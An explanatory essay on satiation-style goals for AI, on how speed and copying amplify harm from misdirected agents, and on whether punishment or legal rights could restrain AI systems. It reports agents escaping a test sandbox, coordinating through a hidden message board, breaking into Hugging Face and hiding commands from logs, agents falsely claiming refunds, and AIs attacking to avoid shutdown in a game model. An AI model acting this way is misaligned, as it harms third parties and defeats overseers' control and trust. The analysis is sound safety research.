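Suppose a gardener wants healthy plants and gives a greenhouse machine the goal of moist soil. If more moisture always counts as better, the machine floods the greenhouse. If the goal is homeostatic, with a target moisture level of 10 that is about right for the plants, the machine stops watering at 10, even though its goal is still moist soil rather than healthy plants.

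With a second need, such as fertiliser, the goal becomes

*U* = −(*x* − 10)² − (*y* − 10)²

If the machine has supplied 10 units of water and 4 of fertiliser, *U* is −36. Another unit of water would lower *U* to −37, while another unit of fertiliser would raise it to −25, so the machine adds fertiliser. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) uses half the same sum of squares, without the minus sign, to measure how far an artificial agent is from its set values.

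A machine whose score is the sum of the two amounts gains nothing by balancing them. If it has 20 units to divide, 20 of water and none of fertiliser scores the same as 10 of each, so if water is slightly cheaper, it will buy only water. Under the homeostatic goal, 20 of water and none of fertiliser scores −200, while 10 of each scores 0.

### Would a machine without satiation go to extremes?

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, argue that living things avoid maximising because too much of something harms the need it was meant to meet. A person needs water, for example, but can die from drinking too much. They contrast this with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine that sacrifices everything else to make more paperclips. A machine that needs moderate amounts of several things would have less to gain from an extreme amount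 of any one.

A machine with a rising goal may also stop early if each step carries a larger penalty for effort than the last. Suppose its goal is *U* = *x* − *x*²/20, where the second term is the penalty for effort. *U* is highest at *x* = 10. Multiplying *U* by 20 and subtracting 100 gives exactly −(*x* − 10)², so this machine would make the same choices as the homeostatic one.

If the penalty on effort falls to a tenth of its original value, the machine with the rising goal continues to *x* = 100, while the homeostatic one still stops at 10. This is a good argument for building in satiation, because fatigue is one of the things that make people stop, and a machine doesn't feel it.

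But a second need offers little protection when the target for the first is wildly wrong. Suppose someone types 1,000 instead of 10 as the target for water, and the machine has 100 units to divide between water and fertiliser. It will put all 100 into water, because even the last unit of water improves its score by 1,801, while the first unit of fertiliser would improve it by only 19.

### Language models that lost the balance

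*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep to limits of this kind. The study ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, ten times each on every test, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model was given the current amounts and its reward, then chose how much to add or consume. In the homeostatic tests, random changes also raised or lowered the amounts, and the reward fell if the model overshot a target.

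Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. With two, they often added far too much of one and neglected the other, even though the quantities were independent. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them and finished 227 units above its target. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and continued this way with a few interruptions until it was adding 325 at a time and the quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target.

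Another test had no upper targets, but each extra unit of a goal was worth less than the one before, so the best policy was to divide ten units per step fairly evenly between two goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so at first, but from the eleventh step it gave everything to one goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance improved results notably, but GPT-4o mini still abandoned one goal by the sixth step of one run.

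The models did somewhat better in a fourth test, where they harvested a resource that grew back. One took too little, and the other took enough to slow regrowth but never used up the supply.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate kinds of failure, and some other runs succeeded to the end. They give no overall failure rates, so the examples show that the models can fail badly but not how often they do.

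The failures don't show that the models wanted more of anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to copy its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. The run of 15, 20, 25 fits this explanation well, since a program that predicts text may simply continue a sequence. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours this explanation but leaves open why the trouble arises only with several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards, usually treats more as better.

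If a model overshoots because it is copying its own earlier actions, rewriting the goal may not help, since the models' rewards already fell when they overshot. An ordinary program that blocked any addition that would exceed the target would stop the overshoot whatever its cause.

Pihlakas and colleagues have since added research from 2026 to their post, but they still report results for only the two original models. Newer models may do better, since they can handle much longer tasks. *BioBlue* doesn't show whether they do, and neither does *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which found that every model it tested broke safety rules in simulated economic tasks. In one example, an agent exceeds its investment limit to earn more. That resembles ignoring a set value, but the agent's main goal in such a task is still to increase an amount rather than keep it at a set level.

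### Wealth and power don't fill anyone up

Satiation also restrains people less than the comparison with hunger suggests, since someone who has eaten enough may still want more money or power. Pihlakas and Kuriakose allow for such wants by separating biological needs, which have an upper limit, from instrumental objectives, which don't. For instrumental objectives, they recommend diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less.

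Diminishing returns slow a pursuit without ending it. Suppose every doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Going from $1 million to $2 million then adds as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, and the next doubling is always worth something, however large the fortune. Rulers who conquered their neighbours were rarely short of food, and they stopped more often because of old age, exhausted armies or other people's resistance than because they had enough.

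A machine with a homeostatic final goal could still have a reason to accumulate things. A reservoir would help the greenhouse machine keep the soil moisture at 10 through every future drought, and a second might help if the first leaked. The set value limits how much water the machine puts on the plants but doesn't directly limit how much it stores.

### Is a modest target ever certain?

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine with a modest target can never be completely sure it has met that target, so it may keep acting to become more certain.

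Suppose a machine must make at least ten paperclips. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and making more than ten earns nothing extra. After making ten and counting them, it assigns a 99% probability to having succeeded, so its expected score is 0.99. If another count raises that probability to 99.9%, its expected score rises by 0.009. A further check might add 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a machine that loses nothing by checking always has a reason to check again. A powerful one might build better and better instruments for checking.

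A homeostatic goal doesn't solve this. Let μ be the machine's best estimate of *x*, and let σ be the standard deviation, which measures its uncertainty. The expected value of −(*x* − 10)² is

−(μ − 10)² − σ²

If the machine estimates that it has made exactly 10 paperclips, it has no reason to make an eleventh. But it can still improve its expected score by reducing σ, the uncertainty in that estimate, so it has a reason to keep measuring.

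A penalty for each check gives the machine a reason to stop. If the penalty is 0.001, a machine that is 99% sure will check once more, for a gain of 0.009, and then stop because the next check would gain only 0.0009. But the designer has to set a penalty for everything the machine might do to become more certain. If checks are penalized but taking over someone else's computer is not, the machine still has a reason to take it over.

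A designer could instead tell the machine that 99% is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and people do it when they accept a decent flat without viewing every other one. Bostrom objects that an extreme plan may also pass the 99% mark, and the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer a mild one.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. Its method makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping their harmlessness score above a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 rated more than 90% of the answers above one threshold as harmless. Some harmful answers still pass, and the method doesn't favor safer answers once they are above the threshold. It also sets no limit on helpfulness, the main goal.

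Bostrom's objection applies to a machine that calculates probabilities and cares about very small gains. An animal stops eating because its urge to eat fades when signals from its body change, not because it is certain that it has eaten enough. A machine that worked this way wouldn't need certainty either, but it would depend on those signals and might find a way to change them without meeting the need.

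### Agents that could reset their own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this possibility with small learning programs in two simulated puzzles. In one, an agent had up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the other, it had 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agents learned through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected.

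Metoyer gave each agent three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with every step until the agent relieved it. The total drive, *D*, was the sum of the three squared needs, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's reward for satisfaction at each step was the amount by which *D* fell. Over a whole attempt of *T* steps, the intermediate values cancel:

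(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ (with *t* = *T*)

Since *D* can't be negative, an agent could earn at most 0.75 from satisfaction. Solving the puzzle quickly earned almost 1 on top of that.

Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. In the door puzzle, 2 of 80 training runs with this action produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the other puzzle, the figures were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

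Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that solving it always earned more reward than not solving it, so the reward didn't favour this failure. The best plans that used the reset did so once or twice and then finished the task. In the door puzzle, those plans earned at least 1.46, with later rewards counting slightly less, while the trained agents typically earned about 0.7. The agents kept their needs low throughout but opened the door in only 14–17% of attempts.

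The agents did not use the reset compulsively, and in two of the four door-puzzle settings they used it less often than an agent choosing at random would have. Their behaviour was close to random overall, and Metoyer concludes that they never learned the task. Metoyer suggests that even random behaviour relieved their needs so well that the rare reward for reaching the goal had little influence on learning, but did not test this explanation.

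Charging the agents for each reset worked. Metoyer tried several prices in one setting of the door puzzle, with 20 runs at each price.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 |

With no satisfaction reward, 11 of 20 runs solved the same puzzle. The simulated needs therefore helped when the agents couldn't reset them and did harm when the agents could reset them without penalty. The fix was easy here because Metoyer had built the reset and knew which action to penalize. A designer who doesn't know how a machine might tamper with its own signals can't penalize the tampering.

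Metoyer recorded 23 predictions before testing them, and 9 failed. One was that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low to restore the task. Another was that agents would learn faster if their needs kept growing, but agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly. Metoyer also expected that many of the agents that failed had partly learned to reach the goal before losing the ability, but this was true of only 7 of the 77 runs that found the goal and later failed.

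Several of the other failed hypotheses concerned a different habit. Agents with no reset kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved the same need. In the door puzzle, this habit became more common as needs grew faster, from none of 20 runs at a slow rate to 18 of 20 at a much faster one. Metoyer predicted it would also last in the other puzzle, but there the agents tried it early in training and gave it up. The agents that kept the habit left their other two needs almost entirely unmet and earned less reward than they would have by solving the puzzle. As in *BioBlue*, a reward that favoured balance did not reliably produce balanced behaviour.

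Metoyer's results show that capping the reward isn't enough to keep an agent working on its task, but they come from two small puzzles and one learning method, so they don't show what a language model would do with a similar reset. The agents lost only the reward for a puzzle, whereas an animal that could switch off its hunger without eating would eventually starve. This is one reason some researchers want to give robots bodies that can fail.

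### More than enough, or the wrong thing

Designers can give a machine a limit without giving it anything like an appetite. A thermostat stops heating at 20 degrees because its maker built in a set value, and a factory robot can stop after 500 parts because someone ordered 500. The danger in a goal of always increasing some quantity comes from the lack of such a limit.

Such a limit can keep a machine from overdoing a useful task if the machine follows it and the set value is right. It offers little protection when the goal itself is bad. A misdirected machine whose goal is to lock exactly ten people in a warehouse will stop at ten instead of locking in everyone it can find, but it will still harm those ten.

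Satiation only pauses a machine's work. A fed animal gets hungry again, and the greenhouse machine has to water again when the soil dries.

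## How much more harm can a misdirected machine do if it never sleeps and can be copied?

A swindler who can never have enough money still has to sleep, can make only one phone call at a time, and can't run the fraud from several places at once. A machine with the same goal has none of these limits unless somebody imposes them.

A single wrong goal can do far more harm when a machine is fast, can be copied and never sleeps, though sleeplessness adds much less than the other two. The two best-documented cases are a spying campaign that used AI agents in 2025 and a break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. In both, the agents did work that would have taken many skilled people, but weak safeguards also made the incidents possible.

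### Awake, fast and in many places

Suppose a company tells an employee to send final demands to a list of 50,000 customers who, unknown to the company, have already paid. The employee sends six letters an hour, eight hours a day. If complaints take two days to reach a manager who can stop the mailing, 96 customers get a letter.

A machine that worked at the same pace but never slept would send 288 letters in those two days, three times as many. A company can get the same increase by hiring people for the evening and night shifts.

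Speed makes a much bigger difference. At one letter a second, the machine finishes the list in just under 14 hours, long before the manager hears of the problem. A hundred copies would need about eight minutes. That leaves almost no time for anyone to step in, though the copies don't add victims here, since one fast machine would have reached everyone anyway.

If the company had hired 100 people instead, recruiting them would have taken time, and one of them might have noticed that the first few customers had already paid. Copies of a program start work immediately, and if one misses the error, the others probably will too, as with the driverless cars that shared a software fault.

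### A small chance, taken many times

Some harmful acts rarely succeed on any one try, such as guessing a password or persuading a stranger to send money. Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a probability *p* = 0.001 of success, a person who gives up after 20 tries succeeds about 2% of the time. An equally skilled machine that makes 1,000 tries succeeds about 63% of the time.

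This overstates the advantage when the tries come from copies of one model, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a blind spot means the model can never get into 90% of targets, and each try at the other 10% has a 1% chance of success. The average chance per try is still 0.001, but more tries help much less.

| Number of tries at one target | Chance of success if tries are independent | Chance of success with the shared blind spot |
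|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% |

Real copies fall somewhere between the two columns. A language model's output is partly random, and an operator can give each copy different instructions, so the copies don't all try exactly the same thing.

The blind spot also gives little reassurance if the attacker doesn't care which target falls. Someone who makes 1,000 tries at each of 30 targets can expect to get into three of them. If the targets' weaknesses are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is about 96%.

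Both columns assume that failed tries cost nothing. If each failure has a chance *d* of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, an attacker who would otherwise never stop succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, that is about 9%. A good alarm therefore removes most of the benefit of never getting tired, as long as somebody responds to it.

### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

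In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who were using its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

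The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. This was misuse, since the hackers wanted the break-ins. But a machine's ability to work without rest and be copied adds to the harm in the same way whether the wrong goal comes from a user or from a fault in training.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. At busy times the agents made thousands of requests, several a second, which no person could match. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, they spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing what Claude had done in 1 to 4 hours. If people's time was the main constraint, the same group could run five to ten times as many operations by doing only 10–20% of the work in each.

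Claude also kept records of each operation over several days, so the hackers could resume one without working out where it had stopped. Separate agents pursued several targets at once. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available tools, and a large enough team of human hackers could probably have done the same work, but with AI the group didn't have to find, pay and trust such a team.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which used up some of the time they had saved. They seem to have failed to break into most of the 30 or so targets, though nobody knows how many a human team would have broken into.

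The scale of the campaign also helped to end it, because the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Anthropic's safeguards had failed at the start, when a false story was enough to get Claude to take part. A human expert hired under the same story might have believed it too, but the hackers would have had to fool each expert separately.

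Most of these figures come from Anthropic alone. The 80–90% figure is an estimate based on the pace and volume of requests. The company did not name the victims, and it also promotes Claude as a tool for defending against such attacks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but some of them got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

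OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' records for six days. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents began the test, each meant to work alone. Some discovered that they could leave notes for each other on a server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

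OpenAI could remove confidential information from this account before publication. The researchers say they stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they made some decisions about the text partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That seems more likely, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

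### What persistence added

OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. The longer they could work on a task, the more likely they were to use the message board. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agent that started the main board first noticed that it could write to the server, then spent seven more hours on its task. It then concluded that the task was impossible and asked other agents for ideas. A student with an impossible exam question might also look for the answer key, but most would get bored or tired and hand in the paper.

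The agents carried on because their training had rewarded persistence and OpenAI had given them the computing budget for it. Lack of fatigue doesn't explain this by itself, since a program can just as easily stop after one failure, and chatbots normally stop when they have answered.

### What copying added

With so many agents, only a tiny proportion had to think of leaving notes. If one agent in 10,000 would have the idea, a test with 20,000 agents has about an 86% chance of including at least one that would. In fact it happened at least twice. One agent started the main board independently of a smaller one that other agents had started five hours earlier.

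Once the board existed, every agent using it could benefit from what any other discovered. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. When an agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers the next day, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a first foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the system.

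Copies also got around the limits on each agent's working time. Every agent had a fixed computing budget, but the founder of the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That agent then assigned work to hundreds of others.

Agents that were about to run out of budget had less to lose and sometimes took greater risks, which made them more useful to the attack. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information, and "recruiters" looked for agents that were almost out of budget.

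The agents knew the attack was outside their instructions, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. At least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but the attack didn't depend on any single agent, whereas one person with doubts among 700 human hackers could have gone to the police.

The cooperation often went wrong. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents overwrote each other's work, and some crashed their own machines. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones no single agent could have, but they can't say how much the coordination helped overall and how much it distracted the agents. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring program.

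### A mistake that hundreds of agents shared

The agents could probably have cheated without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. They didn't use this method, because they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They got this idea from the published paper on the test, but OpenAI had not included that check.

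Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. The repeated-attempts calculation leaves out this kind of shared error. In the example with 30 targets, a shared blind spot protected most of them. Here the shared error made the agents worse at their task and also more dangerous, because it was their reason for breaking into Hugging Face.

Groups of people can share a false belief too, but nearly all of these agents were copies of one model that had read the same paper, and each newcomer found the belief repeated on the message board.

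### What came from poor containment

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before July. In May its agents were already leaving notes on the package server, and an internal team saw one of them use the board and reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded and disabled the server. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the faults it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving notes again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed warnings and failed to act on them.

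The test's design also made misbehavior more likely. Some tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. This result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible, but it suggests that ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the harm.

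Better containment would probably have stopped this attack, but it would have had to be very good, because the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the server software. A single tester might never have found those flaws, but tens of thousands of agents working for days had a much better chance. If a company makes each agent a hundred times less risky but runs a hundred times as many, the total risk stays the same.

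### An order never to stop

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked them to get official answers to nonexistent problems in a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, says that about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website, looking for administrators' login details and claiming to be members of staff.

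Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. If they all came from those 40 agents, each made one about every 12 seconds. A person could click that fast for a while, but the total was so high because 40 agents did it for three hours without a break.

When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The case is weak evidence of what the model would do under normal orders, because the researchers had told it never to stop, but it does show that someone can make a machine dangerously persistent with a few words.

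Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents more capable than July's could take over the whole internet by turning other people's computers into a network it controlled. His forecast can't be checked before March 2027, but people already suspect such attacks where there may be none. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US air traffic systems in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators instead found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and trouble with a router installation.

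### Do agents wear out on long tasks?

AI agents can get worse as a task goes on, even though machines don't get tired. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Even the best models sometimes forgot orders, misread delivery dates or got stuck in strange loops, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report the business's ordinary daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would not have solved the problem.

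Repeated attempts make a machine more likely to succeed when one success is enough, but a task in which every step has to go right becomes harder to complete as it gets longer. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins everything after it, an agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. A break-in combines both kinds of task, because an attacker can fail many times at finding a way in but must then carry out a series of steps correctly.

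Copying makes up for some of this. If ten copies each attempt the 1,000 steps and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one finishes is about 99%. Agents can also save their progress so a new copy can continue from the last good step, much as the founder of the message board handed over its notes.

Newer models can run a business for longer before losing track of it. On a later version of Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned $500 into about $8,000. It also told customers that it had refunded them when it hadn't. A model that loses track of its business can't cheat customers for long, so greater reliability can increase the harm from a badly chosen goal.

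In the more recent Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read about 1,300 very long records and found the agents much less reliable than human researchers. The agents overlooked a lot of data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Yet copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. An agent that makes many mistakes can still do harm if others are working on the same problem and only one has to succeed.

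### Bills, records and a halt for every copy

Running thousands of agents costs enough that a company may notice when they are misdirected. The six-day investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 for each record the agents read. But OpenAI expected to pay for large tests in July, so the cost didn't expose the agents. The agents also ran programs at somebody else's expense, on a computer that another company's customer was renting.

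Agents leave far more evidence than human criminals, who leave no transcript of their thoughts. Investigators could read the written reasoning of nearly every agent on the board, as well as its messages and most of its actions.

The agents tried to tamper with these records, mainly to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained disguised commands, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its scoring and monitoring systems use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. In October METR and Redwood reported another weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier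 AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Records also help only if somebody reads them in time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover its role came on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had cut off the agents itself. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A developer can halt every copy of a model that it controls, which no police force can do with a gang. But even a developer that owns all the computers needs an accurate list of what is running on them. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and had shut down the known copies of the research model and closely related models by 23 July. Six days later, it found one more version still running.

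OpenAI has also stopped work on models that weren't involved. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape during the second pause. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, though OpenAI says they found no easy route that also hid their activity from its monitors. The company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

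These pauses show that a company can stop thousands of agents without persuading or overpowering any of them. But a company can't pause copies that somebody else controls. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts because the spies were using Claude through its service, but it could not have stopped them from using a model on their own computers.

A mass halt may have helped end the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

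## Can people restrain a machine that cannot be hurt?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could shut down the models behind them. No government can switch off its citizens, so societies restrain people in ways that depend on their having bodies. Police can lock up a thief, and the threat of prison deters others from stealing. A tyrant eventually dies, and while he rules he needs thousands of soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse to help.

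Most of this works badly on machines. People can restrain a machine in other ways, and some are more complete than prison, because a program with no computer to run on can't do anything. But only the people who control a machine can use these methods, which do little to restrain those people.

### When a threat deters

A threat deters people who weigh it up if the chance of punishment, *p*, times the loss, *L*, exceeds the gain from the offence, *G*:

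*pL* > *G*

Economists have analysed crime in roughly this way since Gary Becker's work in 1968. For example, an offence might gain the offender 10 and carry a 0.2 chance of punishment.

| Loss if punished | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a person facing years in prison) | 20 | Yes |
| 30 (a machine that would lose progress on its goals) | 6 | No |
| 0 (a machine with a complete backup) | 0 | No |

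The threat works only if the loss is more than 50. For most people, prison is easily a loss that large, because nobody gets the years back.

A machine may recover nearly everything people take from it. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher asks why an AI would fear being turned off if it was confident that someone would restart it. He gives an AI's mind a high value and its body only a modest one, so police who seize a robot take the less valuable part. To impose a serious loss, they would have to find and delete every copy of its mind.

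Catching more offenders can make up for a small penalty. If the chance of punishment rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected loss for the machine with 30 to lose would be 12, and the threat would deter it. Investigators may be able to catch AI agents more often than people because agents leave records.

A penalty can't restrain a machine that ignores it. Human Rights Watch points out that the threat of punishment wouldn't influence an armed robot's decisions unless the robot understood that it would be punished. Fear can deter people without any calculation. A driver who sees a police car slows down before thinking about the size of the fine.

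### Giving machines something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems legal rights so that the law has something to take away. They have in mind future systems about as capable as people, with goals somewhat different from their owners'. A company will want to replace such a system because a successor whose goals overlap with the company's by 80% is worth much more than one whose goals overlap by 40%. The system can therefore expect deletion or retraining even if it behaves well, so threatening to delete it for behaving badly adds no deterrent. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler, who made the same point about capital punishment when he argued that someone who already faces execution has no reason to stop at one murder.

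In the formula, *L* is the difference between what the machine has if it obeys and what it has after punishment. If it expects to be deleted whether or not it obeys, *L* is zero.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might develop a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could then fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business. If the machine with 30 to lose also owned property worth 30, a 0.2 chance of losing both would give it an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the threat would deter it.

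They also model a conflict between people and AIs as a game in which "attack" includes anything people do to stop the AIs pursuing their goals, such as shutting them down or retraining them.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

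A simple right not to be deleted might not solve this. AIs would obey only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people would keep control only if they got more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack is worth 5,000, people can give up enough of it to meet both conditions, but if it is worth 3,999, no division works. Trade avoids this problem because it increases the total, and a side that destroys its trading partner loses all the future gains.

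Trade doesn't guarantee peace, even in the model. If either side expects an attack, it still does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

The most obvious objection is that property would make a dangerous machine more powerful. If the extra 30 also raised its gain from crime from 10 to 13, the expected loss of 12 would no longer deter it. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights should come with duties. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence, and regulators could demand copies of their weights. They would also have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their workings private. Penalties would depend on how far an offence helped the AI escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. These conditions are sensible, but a machine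 might be good enough at hiding violations that regulators would miss them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade with people at all, but they think it would have to be very powerful. An AI that did everything better than people might still pay them to maintain its computers, because it could spend its own time on more valuable work. But if the AI were short of something people need to live, such as energy, what it took to keep them alive could be worth more to it than their work.

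AIs would also have to believe that people would keep their side of the bargain. Parliaments can repeal rights, and people might grant them only to buy time. Trade helps a little, since people would lose its benefits too if they broke the bargain.

It is also unclear who would pay the fine. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems when one program can run as a million copies. Fining a whole group of people for what one of them did would be unjust, but fining every copy might be the only penalty that copies with a shared goal would respond to.

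The proposal depends on machines judging penalties accurately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, so they might have misjudged a fine just as badly. Salib and Goldstein themselves expect the rights to make little difference for systems that people can still reliably switch off.

### Who should answer for a robot's crime?

Courts also punish offenders to give victims justice, which is difficult when the offender is a machine, even one its makers could deter. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

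The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they could not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander took a risk by launching the aircraft, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it attacks.

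He then considers punishing the machine. An army could dock any wages it had, confine it or destroy it. But Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it did, the army would have defeated its own purpose, since losing the robot would be as bad as losing a soldier.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. He compares them to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and considers Sparrow's version the most fully developed.

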